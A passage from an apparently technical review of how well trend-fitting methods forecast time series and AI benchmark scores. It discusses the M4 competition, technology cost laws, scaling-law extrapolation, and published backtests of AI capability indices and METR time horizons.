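| Average weighted by features | 1.759 | 0.784 | 0.688 | 0.807 |

Overall, selection reduced the median error by 2.8% compared with the best single method, and weighted averaging reduced it by 5.6%. The gain from selection was nearly 10% on yearly data and almost zero on monthly data. A related system that used features to weight nine methods came second in M4, about 2% behind the winner.

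The generator contains an assumption about which series the world produces, so these gains are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, Kang and colleagues gave each component of the model a 90% chance of being a process that can wander without returning to a fixed level. They compared the generated series with real ones by dividing a map of the features into 900 cells. Only 1.7% of the cells contained yearly M4 series but no generated ones. The generated series therefore covered nearly all the kinds of yearly series in M4, though not necessarily in the same proportions.

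A benchmark forecaster could build a similar generator for S-curves with noise, ceilings and occasional breaks. The selector would then depend on the break frequency and ceilings the forecaster chose. It would also need features that can be computed from a short series. One GRATIS feature uses correlations between values up to ten steps apart, which can't be computed for a benchmark with four or five scores.

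### No champion at long horizons

Almost every new neural forecasting method has been published with a comparison that it won. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether such wins held up for five leading models. Four of the five had won between 71% and 94% of the squared-error comparisons in the papers that introduced them, at least by one way of counting. Brigato and colleagues tuned all five in the same way and trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 data sets, which covered subjects such as electricity use, weather and brain activity. The forecasts ran 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead.

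Almost all of iTransformer's lead in average squared error came from one data set of brain recordings. With that data set included, its error was 0.570 and the next best model's was 0.712. Without it, the two averages are 0.483 and 0.486. The average ranks of the five models were between 2.93 and 3.21, where 3 is the middle. On a smaller group of six data sets, three different models came first, depending on which forecast horizon was left out.

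Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, to show how easily a new model can rank first. It had the best average rank, but a test of whether the six models' ranks differed by more than chance gave a *p*-value of 0.95. Their paper reports a significant difference for only one pair of models, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of the 14 data sets. This is weak evidence, because two equally good models would split the data sets at least that unevenly 5.7% of the time. Six models form 15 pairs, so chance could easily produce one such result.

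Tuning often mattered more than the choice of model. On one weather task, it reduced the simplest model's error by 15%. In a benchmark forecast, the comparable settings are the fitting window and fitting rule. If a comparison adjusts these carefully for a favoured curve but uses defaults for the others, its results will partly reflect the unequal tuning.

Two earlier benchmark studies had recommended linear models for data with unclear patterns and transformers, a type of neural network, for data with clear ones. Brigato and colleagues compared one model of each type on one data set of each kind, and the transformer won both times. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few data sets. The result is consistent with the gains that Kang and colleagues found, because features can help only if the candidates' errors differ from series to series, and the nine M3 methods differed much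 more than these five neural models did.

The criticism continued in 2026. Brigato and colleagues published their paper as *There are no Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* in a journal. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* argues that fixed data sets and average errors have turned a means of assessing forecasts into the goal of the research. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* attributes inconsistent results to design differences that researchers dismiss as implementation details.

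The data in this field are very different from benchmark scores. The shortest of the 14 data sets has 7,588 time points, and many have daily or seasonal cycles. But if researchers with this much data can't establish which method is best, a forecaster should be sceptical of a ranking based on six benchmarks with a few scores each.

### Growth curves for new and old technologies

Technology forecasters have worked with series that look more like benchmark scores. In 1993 Peg Young fitted nine growth curves to a varied collection of technology series. Her main result was a procedure for choosing a curve from the characteristics of the data before fitting any of them, so she too did not recommend one curve for every series. Two years later, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 17 growth curves on 25 series from telephone markets. The logistic, the Gompertz and a local version of the logistic,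 which starts each forecast from the latest value, did better than more complicated curves. As in their later simulations, they found a group of suitable curves rather than a single best one.

*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) compared four S-curves on 25 series for technologies that were losing their market to a successor. The logistic curve and the Bass curve, which models how products spread through advertising and imitation, were consistently the best. MacRae also scaled all 25 series to the same level and duration and averaged them into one typical decline. Forecasts based on this average were about as accurate as those from the two best curves.

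Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three known values matched or beat all of these methods. MacRae also gave 12 of the series to an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience. Their pooled forecasts were competitive with the best curves. When the managers saw the numbers in a table instead of a graph, they beat every curve he tested.

These declines resemble the fall in a benchmark's error rate as its scores approach the ceiling, since both are short series that follow an S-shape between two limits. MacRae's results suggest that a forecaster with very few benchmark scores could use the curve shape of finished benchmarks and lose little accuracy, and that the type of curve may hardly matter for forecasts of the next few months. However, when a technology begins to decline, a forecaster already knows most of its history, including the peak, but doesn't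 yet know how fast scores will rise on a new benchmark at 10%.

Unlike market share, which measures how many people use a technology, a benchmark measures how well a system performs. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood et al., 2012) compares nine models for predicting the performance of 25 technologies in six markets. The paper's own model, Step And Wait, treats progress as jumps separated by periods without improvement. It predicted better than smooth curves such as the Gompertz and the Bass. Moore's law, which in its general form assumes a constant percentage improvement each year, didn't hold for all the technologies even within a single market.

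A frontier series has the same form, since it stays flat until a new model sets a record. Step And Wait also forecasts how long the next improvement will take to arrive, which a smooth curve does not. But its inventors ran the comparison it won, and the experience with neural forecasters shows that new methods often win comparisons run by their inventors.

### Technology costs and the size of the error

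*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws for technology costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and solar panels, with 10 to 39 years of data each. The two laws that received the most attention were Moore's law, which in its general form has costs falling exponentially with time, and Wright's law, which has them falling as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

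Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The most flexible law, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the statistical comparison. The differences between the remaining five were small. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. If benchmarks behave similarly, the size of a forecast's error will depend more on the benchmark than on which reasonable curve the forecaster chooses.

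Wright's law and Moore's law made almost the same forecasts because production of nearly all 62 technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Devendra Sahal had pointed out earlier that the two laws are equivalent in that case. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where *x* is cumulative production, and *x* grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of *wg*. The forecasts diverge only when production growth changes. Similarly, the date and the amount of computing power would diverge as predictors of AI progress if investment slowed.

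*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms the near-tie between the two laws, using forecasts based on the latest five yearly changes. In the vast majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging their forecasts would therefore add little accuracy, unlike the combinations that did well in the M competitions.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift,

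y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + noise.

The random walk forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. A regression line, by contrast, need not pass through the latest value. The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues, for example, began with a sharp one-year drop because costs had recently risen above the long-run line. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk is more accurate than the regression line on average, especially over short horizons.

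If the noise in each year is independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the yearly changes, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which matters more for longer forecasts. The fraction in front is there because the variance is also estimated. The table gives the square root of the result, so a value of 4.5 means a typical error of 4.5 times the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

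| Years ahead | Trend from 5 changes | Trend from 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The formula doesn't depend on how fast a technology improves, and the scaling removes differences in noise, so Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors of 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Most of the series were too short to test separately. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They set the strength of this effect to 0.63, which made the predicted errors match the observed ones across the range of horizons. A direct estimate from the individual series gave only 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution of errors didn't fit. The match is therefore partly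 the result of tuning, although a single number had to fit 20 horizons.

Their forecast for solar panels uses the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, an average fall of about 10% a year over 33 years, and a standard deviation of 0.15 in the yearly changes in the logarithm of the price. The forecast for 2030 is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. With the carry-over effect, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is 1.03, so the 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. For the price not to fall at all, the error would have to be at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%. If the shocks were independent, the probability would be only 1.3%, but the record of other technologies justifies the wider range.

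This result is a calibrated error size, which a benchmark forecaster could use without knowing which curve is best. It depends on the assumption that every technology follows the same kind of random process, with its own trend and amount of noise. The method suits measures without a ceiling, such as the logarithm of the time horizon or a capability index. Percentage scores would first need a transformation such as the logit, so the forecaster would again have to choose a scale.

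Several differences could make the errors for AI larger than the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster can't know in advance which benchmarks will stall, and so can't remove them. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier progress. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose costs fell by 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale, while a doubling time of 207 days means that the time horizon rises by about 1.2 a year on that scale. Finally, the formula requires more than three past changes. The four scores in the earlier example give only three, which are too few to estimate well how noisy the series is, so the expected squared error is infinite.

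M4 also tested how well forecasters estimated their own uncertainty. The University of Nicosia reports that the two most accurate entries gave well-calibrated 95% intervals, while earlier methods had usually made them much too narrow. The first learned from thousands of series at once and the second from the features of many series, so both could draw on errors from series other than the one they were forecasting.

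### Curves plotted against data or computing power

Machine-learning researchers also extrapolate learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as it trains on more data, and scaling laws, which describe how error changes with the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power used in training. Researchers control the quantity on the horizontal axis, so they can produce a long curve with little noise by training more models. Tests on these curves show which formulas extrapolate well when there are many data points.

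Felix Mohr and colleagues released the Learning Curve Database in 2022, with curves for 20 classification algorithms on 246 data sets. Here too, several formulas did best at extrapolation, all of them with four parameters. In an expanded version released in 2025, about one curve in seven, almost twice the previous estimate, departed significantly from the usual assumption that error falls steadily and at a decreasing rate. Such curves were much more common for some algorithms than for others, and they were harder to fit.

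Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Behnam Neyshabur and Xiaohua Zhai argued in 2022 that researchers should judge scaling laws by their error on larger models or data sets left out of the fit. They proposed a curve that starts near the error of random guessing, follows a power law in the middle and levels off at the lowest possible error. On image and language tasks, it extrapolated more accurately than three earlier formulas. They also released 90 tasks on which others could repeat the test.

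Ethan Caballero and colleagues used those tasks later that year to test a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where *x* is the amount of data or computing power and *y* is the error. For small *x*, the part of the error above *a* falls as a power law with exponent c₀. Around *x* = *d*, the exponent changes to c₀ + c₁, and *f* determines how gradual the change is. The formula extrapolated best on about 70% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. This is the clearest win for a single formula in any of these comparisons, although its inventors ran the test and a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were.

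The amount of data can explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of simple curves on telephone markets and short yearly series. The formula has six parameters with one break, and each further break adds three. Researchers can estimate them from dozens of precise measurements, but four or five benchmark scores are too few to determine even six parameters, and noise would make the estimates unreliable in a somewhat longer series.

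More recent studies examine how researchers fit the formula. In a 2025 survey of more than 50 papers on scaling, Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer found that 45 used a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit, and changing those details could alter a study's conclusions. Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 published models. They found that families of models are often similar enough for a forecaster to predict a large model's performance from a single smaller model of the same design, taking the scaling law's remaining parameters from other families. In much the same way, MacRae used other series to estimate an average decline, and Farmer and Lafond used them to estimate a shared carry-over effect, because a short record can't supply these values.

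The models on a scaling curve usually share a design and a training method, while successive records on a benchmark come from different developers who change both. Breaks, or changes of slope, are therefore more likely in benchmark series. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that even their broken scaling law can't predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. The formula can describe a change of slope only once the measurements have begun to show it.

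## Backtests on AI benchmark scores

Few researchers have run backtests on AI benchmark scores. Epoch AI published the broadest comparison of trend families in April 2026 to find out whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to four capability measures, prepared the data in four ways, and judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fitting window.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

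The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started well above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

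On each measure taken alone, several faster-than-linear curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test is too short to distinguish such curves. If an index now gains 25 points a year, a straight line adds 12.5 points in six months, and a quadratic whose yearly rate rises by 10 points each year adds 13.75. Over three years, the line adds 75 points and the quadratic adds 120.

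Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The earliest fit uses data up to January 2025, so this backtest contains no forecast made before reasoning models appeared.

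The agreement among the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. The same model releases drive all three, and FrontierMath results enter both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

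### What a forecaster could have known in 2024

Epoch AI's backtest of the ECI starts with data up to June 2024. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, that September. A fit to the data up to June therefore has no points for the reasoning-model line, and adding a single reasoning model would not be enough to estimate the line's slope, so the method could not have predicted the jump.

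An invented example shows where its advantage comes from. Suppose a company releases a record-setting model every three months, and scores on an index rise by 10 points a year. The first reasoning model then scores 4 points above the old trend, and later reasoning models improve by 25 points a year. The forecaster uses two years of data to predict the score six months ahead.

| Time of the forecast | One line | Separate lines | Line through the last two scores | Actual score |
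|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the first reasoning model | 132.5 | 132.5 | 132.5 | 140.3 |
| At the release of the second reasoning model | 142.5 | 152.8 | 152.8 | 152.8 |

Before the change, there is only one line to extend, so every method has the same error. After it, fitting a separate line to reasoning models gives exactly the right forecast, but so does a line through the last two scores, which requires no knowledge of what a reasoning model is. If reasoning models set all the later records, fitting them separately is the same as discarding the older data. If the scores were noisy, a line through only two points would do worse, and knowing when the change happened would help more.

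This split also benefits from hindsight. In early 2024 a forecaster could have divided models by size, by developer or by whether they accept images, and had no evidence that reasoning would matter most. Even now, the reasoning category combines several changes. Epoch AI notes that developers started to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

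A forecaster in 2024 could have used another of the eight candidates, the piecewise linear curve, without knowing about reasoning models. It adds a trend break only if the better fit outweighs the Bayesian information criterion's penalty for extra parameters, so it can add one only after some releases have departed from the old trend. Across the three measures that accelerated, it predicted less accurately than the separate lines.

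Epoch AI's results are good evidence that one straight line no longer describes progress since 2023 on these three measures. They are weaker evidence for using the two-line method in future, because that method assumes that reasoning models will keep improving at a constant rate. If another change in training alters that rate, the method will again need data from several new releases before it can adjust.

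### A line drawn in autumn 2024

To test their method, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the estimated capabilities of record-setting models up to October 2024 and extended it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the capabilities of later models. Every model that set a record after the cut-off was a reasoning model, and Ho and colleagues deliberately chose this date as the most pessimistic one for their method.

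Whether the miss counts as slight depends on the scale. Their estimates put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 1.81 units and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2.65. If we start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and add 0.352 units a year, the growth rate that they estimated for the period before April 2024, we get 2.21 for August 2025. This isn't the line they drew, but it indicates how large the error could be. The gap of 0.44 units is small compared with the whole range of models. However, their formula for converting capability into a time horizon is

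time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

so 0.44 units correspond to a fivefold difference in the length of task.

The test also gave the line some advantage, because Ho and colleagues estimated the older models' capabilities partly from scores that nobody had in 2024.

When they estimated the date of a single trend break from the data, it fell in April 2024. The growth rate was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as high. They cite a similar change in the time horizon, whose doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024.

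The fitted curve bends in April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out, possibly because it can bend but can't jump. If capability jumped in September and then grew faster, a continuous curve would have to bend earlier to reach the new level. With these two growth rates, a jump of 0.14 units would be enough to make the bend five months earlier. The estimated date is therefore compatible with reasoning models being the cause, but doesn't confirm it.

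Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how reliably their procedure detects accelerations. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, and this share ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a doubling is as likely as not and the procedure never misses one, 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%, of the accelerations it reports would be real. The measured factor of 1.95 was just below the factor of 2 they required to report an acceleration.

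A forecaster who switches to a steeper line at the first sign of acceleration will sometimes react to noise. Waiting for more evidence reduces that risk but, if the acceleration is real, prolongs the period in which the forecaster underestimates progress.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

Epoch AI compared curves on measures without a ceiling, whereas Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted percentage scores on six benchmarks, using 38 language models from a public leaderboard. They compared two inputs, the model's release date and the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. They also compared two methods. The one-step method predicts the score directly from the input with a logistic curve. The two-step method first predicts a general measure of capability, then converts it into a score.

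They tried two capability measures. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the RMSE of each method on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
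|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The best method used release date to predict PC-1, then PC-1 to predict the benchmark score. The second-best used Elo instead of PC-1. Adding Elo as an intermediate step improved forecasts from release dates but made forecasts from computing power much worse.

All six methods use the same trend family. The two-step version predicts capability with a straight line and converts it into a score with a logistic curve, so the result is a logistic curve in the input, as it is for the one-step method and for the capability index in the first section. The one-step method fits its curve only to record-setting models, while the two-step method uses all available models to estimate how capability translates into scores. The fall in RMSE from 0.125 to 0.082 is therefore evidence for using more data. It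 doesn't show that a logistic curve predicts better than a straight line or an exponential.

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window, predicting each group from all the earlier ones. They calculated the error only on record-setting models and excluded groups without any from the average. Some test periods lasted only about two months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

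In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all later models from their actual PC-1, Elo, computing power or release date. Release date did worst, with an RMSE of 0.146, compared with 0.068 for PC-1. Developers release small, weak models alongside large, strong ones, so the date alone predicts the best model's score much better than an arbitrary model's.

The scores suggest that different methods would do best on different benchmarks, though the published averages for the six methods don't show whether this happened. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, no later model beat the January 2024 record of 51%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the record rose only from 34% in November 2023 to 38% the following summer. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, it rose from 7% to 38% in the spring of 2024. A method that predicts almost no change would do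 well on GPQA and very badly on those MATH problems.

Pimpale and colleagues didn't include a no-change forecast, but we can estimate its error from the scores they publish. If it predicts that every record in a group will equal the best score from the earlier groups, its RMSE is between about 6 and 10 percentage points, depending on whether each record or each test group has equal weight. The best of the six methods had an RMSE of 8.2 points. This is only a rough recalculation, but it suggests that over such short periods, the best method may have been no more accurate than a no-change forecast. MATH accounts for about two thirds of the no-change forecast's total squared error.

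Some of the scores also look wrong. In the data, Qwen2-72B scores 38% on MATH and its successor Qwen2.5-72B only 1%, which is more likely due to a problem with answer formats or grading than to a loss of ability. A score that is too low is left out of a frontier series, but the second step of the two-step method uses all models, so errors like this can distort its curve.

### Scores plotted against computing power

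*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same six benchmarks with thousands of models. It estimated the score developers can reach with a given amount of computing power for pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text. For each benchmark, it fitted a boundary that 98% of models with that amount of computing power should score at or below. Using the 98th percentile instead of the highest score makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual model.

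They compared four types of boundary. The first is constant at all levels of computing power, and the second has a separate level for each range of computing power. The third is a sigmoid, an S-shaped logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. The fourth and most flexible is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which they constrained never to fall. They divided the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted each boundary to one period and tested it on the next.

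The calibration error in the table is the gap between 98% and the share of models on or below the boundary. The pinball loss measures how far the boundary is from the true 98th percentile, and it penalizes a boundary 49 times as heavily for being a point too low as for being a point too high.

| Type of boundary | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss × 1,000, next period |
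|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1% | 3.6% | 6.23 |
| Separate levels | 1.7% | 2.8% | 5.00 |
| Spline | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.93 |

The separate levels were best calibrated in the period used for the fit, but the sigmoid was best calibrated in the next period. The sigmoid and the spline had nearly the same pinball loss. The constant boundary was clearly the worst on both measures, so computing power helps to predict the attainable score.

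On four of the six benchmarks (GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro and BBH), the share of new models below the sigmoid boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%, so up to 4% could have been above it, twice the intended share. Too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues then tested another 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The older boundaries still roughly marked the best attainable scores, with the main exceptions again on MATH.

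This backtest covers changes over time but not extrapolation to more computing power, because Zhang and colleagues scored each boundary only over the range of computing power that both periods shared. To predict next year's best score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much computing power developers will use, and extend the sigmoid if they use more than before.

The stability also depends on which quantity stays fixed. In a separate analysis that uses parameter count instead of computing power, the attainable MMLU-Pro score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% over the whole period. Newer models of a given size usually train on more text, which takes more computing power. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues collected, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion was trained on 15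 trillion. A curve can therefore be stable when plotted against computing power and still shift upwards when plotted against model size or release date.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests extrapolation to more computing power, though only within a single training run. A sigmoid fitted to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps matched the data well, but it overshot the true accuracy when extended to 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the computing power, with an RMSE of 0.11. The study also fitted power laws to proxy metrics, which stand in for accuracy and change more steadily during training. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the extended power law came very close to the value at the held-out checkpoint. Forecasts may therefore improve more from a change of measure than from a different curve.

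### Earlier tests on single tasks

The earlier research began with a 2022 blog post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, which checked whether tasks that improve quickly between a small and a medium-sized model also improve quickly between the medium-sized and a large one. For Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, gains in the first step explained only 4% of the variation in gains in the second (an R² of 0.04). The correlations for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models were close to zero.

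Noise can produce such a result even when tasks differ consistently in how fast they improve. The medium-sized model's score enters both gains. If it is too high by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Suppose each task has the same true gain in both steps, these gains have variance *v* across tasks, and every score contains independent noise with variance *s*. The correlation between the two measured gains is then

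(v − s) / (v + 2s).

The correlation is −0.5 with pure noise, zero when the true differences between tasks are as large as the noise, and 0.2 (an R² of 0.04) when *v* is 1.75 times *s*. Commenters on the post pointed out that some tasks had only about 100 questions and that a near-zero correlation could mean signal and noise were cancelling out. The author replied that they were unlikely to cancel so exactly every time.

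A low correlation also isn't evidence against S-curves. Suppose two tasks improve at the same rate on the logit scale. One goes from 5% to 22% to 61%, and the other from 40% to 78% to 95%. The task with the smaller first gain has the larger second gain, so the correlation is negative even though a logistic curve predicts both tasks perfectly. Repeating the Gopher comparison on the logit scale still showed no correlation, so this effect can't fully explain the result.

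Another objection was that comparing two or three models at a time wastes information. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen of Epoch AI, covers many more, with 11 model designs in 36 sizes. Owen first used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss, the error in predicting text, from its size and amount of training data. He then fitted a sigmoid from loss to benchmark score, leaving out the models trained with the most computing power so he could test the predictions on them.

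Forecasts of overall scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, had an average error of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts were still more accurate than a simple average for each task. They worked only after models had made some progress, because weak models' scores were little help in predicting when a steep rise would begin.

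These results explain part of the disagreement with the blog post. Averaging many tasks reduces noise, and a longer series reveals a curve that a comparison of successive gains can miss. But Owen assumes the forecaster knows the future model's size and training data, so the 6-point error doesn't include the error in predicting how much computing power developers will use.

### Pooling hundreds of short series

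Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used more benchmarks instead of more models. They first studied speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because its records form much longer series. They found that improvements in the record times shrink according to a power law. They then applied a similar model to 254 machine-learning benchmarks, each with at least four successive records.

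For each benchmark, *R* is the error rate of the record-setting system and *n* is the number of the improvement. The model is

ln(logit R_n − logit R_(n+1)) = α + β ln n + noise.

Every benchmark has its own α, which determines how large its improvements are, but all the α values come from one normal distribution. The exponent β is the same for all benchmarks. The estimates for a benchmark with only a few records therefore also draw on data from the other 253. The estimate of β was −0.57, so on the logit scale the fourth improvement is typically 45% as large as the first.

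To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on each benchmark and predicted its size. They compared the power law with an exponential decay, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant percentage, and with a forecast of no improvement. The L2 error in the table gives large misses more weight than the L1 error does.

| Forecast | L2 error | L1 error |
|---|---|---|
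| No improvement | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Power-law decay | 16.9% | 10.6% |

Both decay models clearly beat the forecast of no improvement, but that forecast was always wrong because the test included only cases in which someone set another record. The decay models also don't predict when the next record will come.

Erdil and Sevilla concluded that their data could not show whether successive improvements shrink according to a power law or exponentially. The benchmarks averaged fewer than four usable improvements each, and the two curves are almost the same over such a short series. Under a power law with β at −0.57, the first four improvements have relative sizes of 1, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.45. Under an exponential decay in which each improvement is 23% smaller than the one before, the sizes are 1, 0.77, 0.59 and 0.46. By the 13th improvement, the most that any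 benchmark in the data had, the power law gives 0.23 and the exponential decay 0.04. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper, also says the evidence is not definitive because there are too few long series.

The size of a single improvement remains hard to predict under either model. The upper end of the 95% range for the next improvement is about 50 times the lower end. About one in 50 improvements should be ten times as large as recent ones.

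### The same models on newer questions

The newest backtest has many more series, but they measure something different. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 data sets of dated questions, such as questions about news articles. The series show how the same models' accuracy changes as the questions become more recent. For example, two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on later news questions but worse on later scientific citations.

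Repeating the latest value had an average error about one third lower than averaging all past values for yearly forecasts, and about one fifth lower for monthly ones. All five methods that model the series explicitly had even lower errors for monthly forecasts. They included a straight line, exponential smoothing and Chronos-2, a neural network trained to forecast time series. Like Epoch AI's results, these favour using recent data, but there were no new model releases that could cause a jump in Thomas and colleagues' data.

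### Which method won where

The table lists the winner of each comparison, but none of the comparisons tests a logistic curve over time against a straight line and an exponential on the percentage scores of successive models. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison leaves out the logistic curve, and all six methods in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues are logistic. The evidence therefore doesn't settle the choice between the 68% and 77% forecasts in the first section's example.

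| Backtest | What it predicts | Most accurate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | ECI, time horizon and mathematics index | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Seven other curves, several of them close |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | WeirdML V2 index | One straight line | Seven other curves |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Records on six benchmarks | Release date to PC-1 to score | Five other logistic methods |
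| Zhang and colleagues | Attainable scores for a given computing power | Sigmoid by calibration, tied with the spline by pinball loss | Constant and separate levels |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Single tasks for models with more computing power | Sigmoid | Average for each task |
| Erdil and Sevilla | Size of the next record improvement | Power-law decay, narrowly | Exponential decay and no improvement |
| Thomas and colleagues | Accuracy of the same models on next month's questions | All five explicit forecasting methods | Latest value and historical average |

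## Published extrapolations checked against later results

A published forecast is made before the scores that test it exist, so researchers can't tune it to favour a particular curve, as they can with a backtest. Only a few published extrapolations of AI progress state their method, give numbers and can now be checked against later data. One of these cases compares an S-curve with an exponential, which the backtests on percentage scores don't do.

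### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, dispute METR's claim that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. In their February 2026 version, they fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was in June 2025.

Their table of errors lists a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Both errors are calculated in raw time, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve is 20% too low everywhere, its miss on a 5-minute horizon adds 1 to the sum of squared errors in minutes and its miss on a 150-minute horizon adds 900, but the two misses are equal on the log scale. In raw time, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

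The best-fitting sigmoid also could not have had a larger squared error than METR's line on the data used for the fit, even if growth really is exponential, because a logistic curve can closely approximate an exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that all their errors are in-sample, and that their models have more parameters.

Later measurements appear to exceed the sigmoid's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, here June 2025. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, the record-setting models on either side of that date, which implies a ceiling between about 3 and 5 hours. METR's revised estimates of 121 and 214 minutes imply a ceiling between about 4 and 7 hours. Both ranges are rough reconstructions from the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month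 as the paper, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

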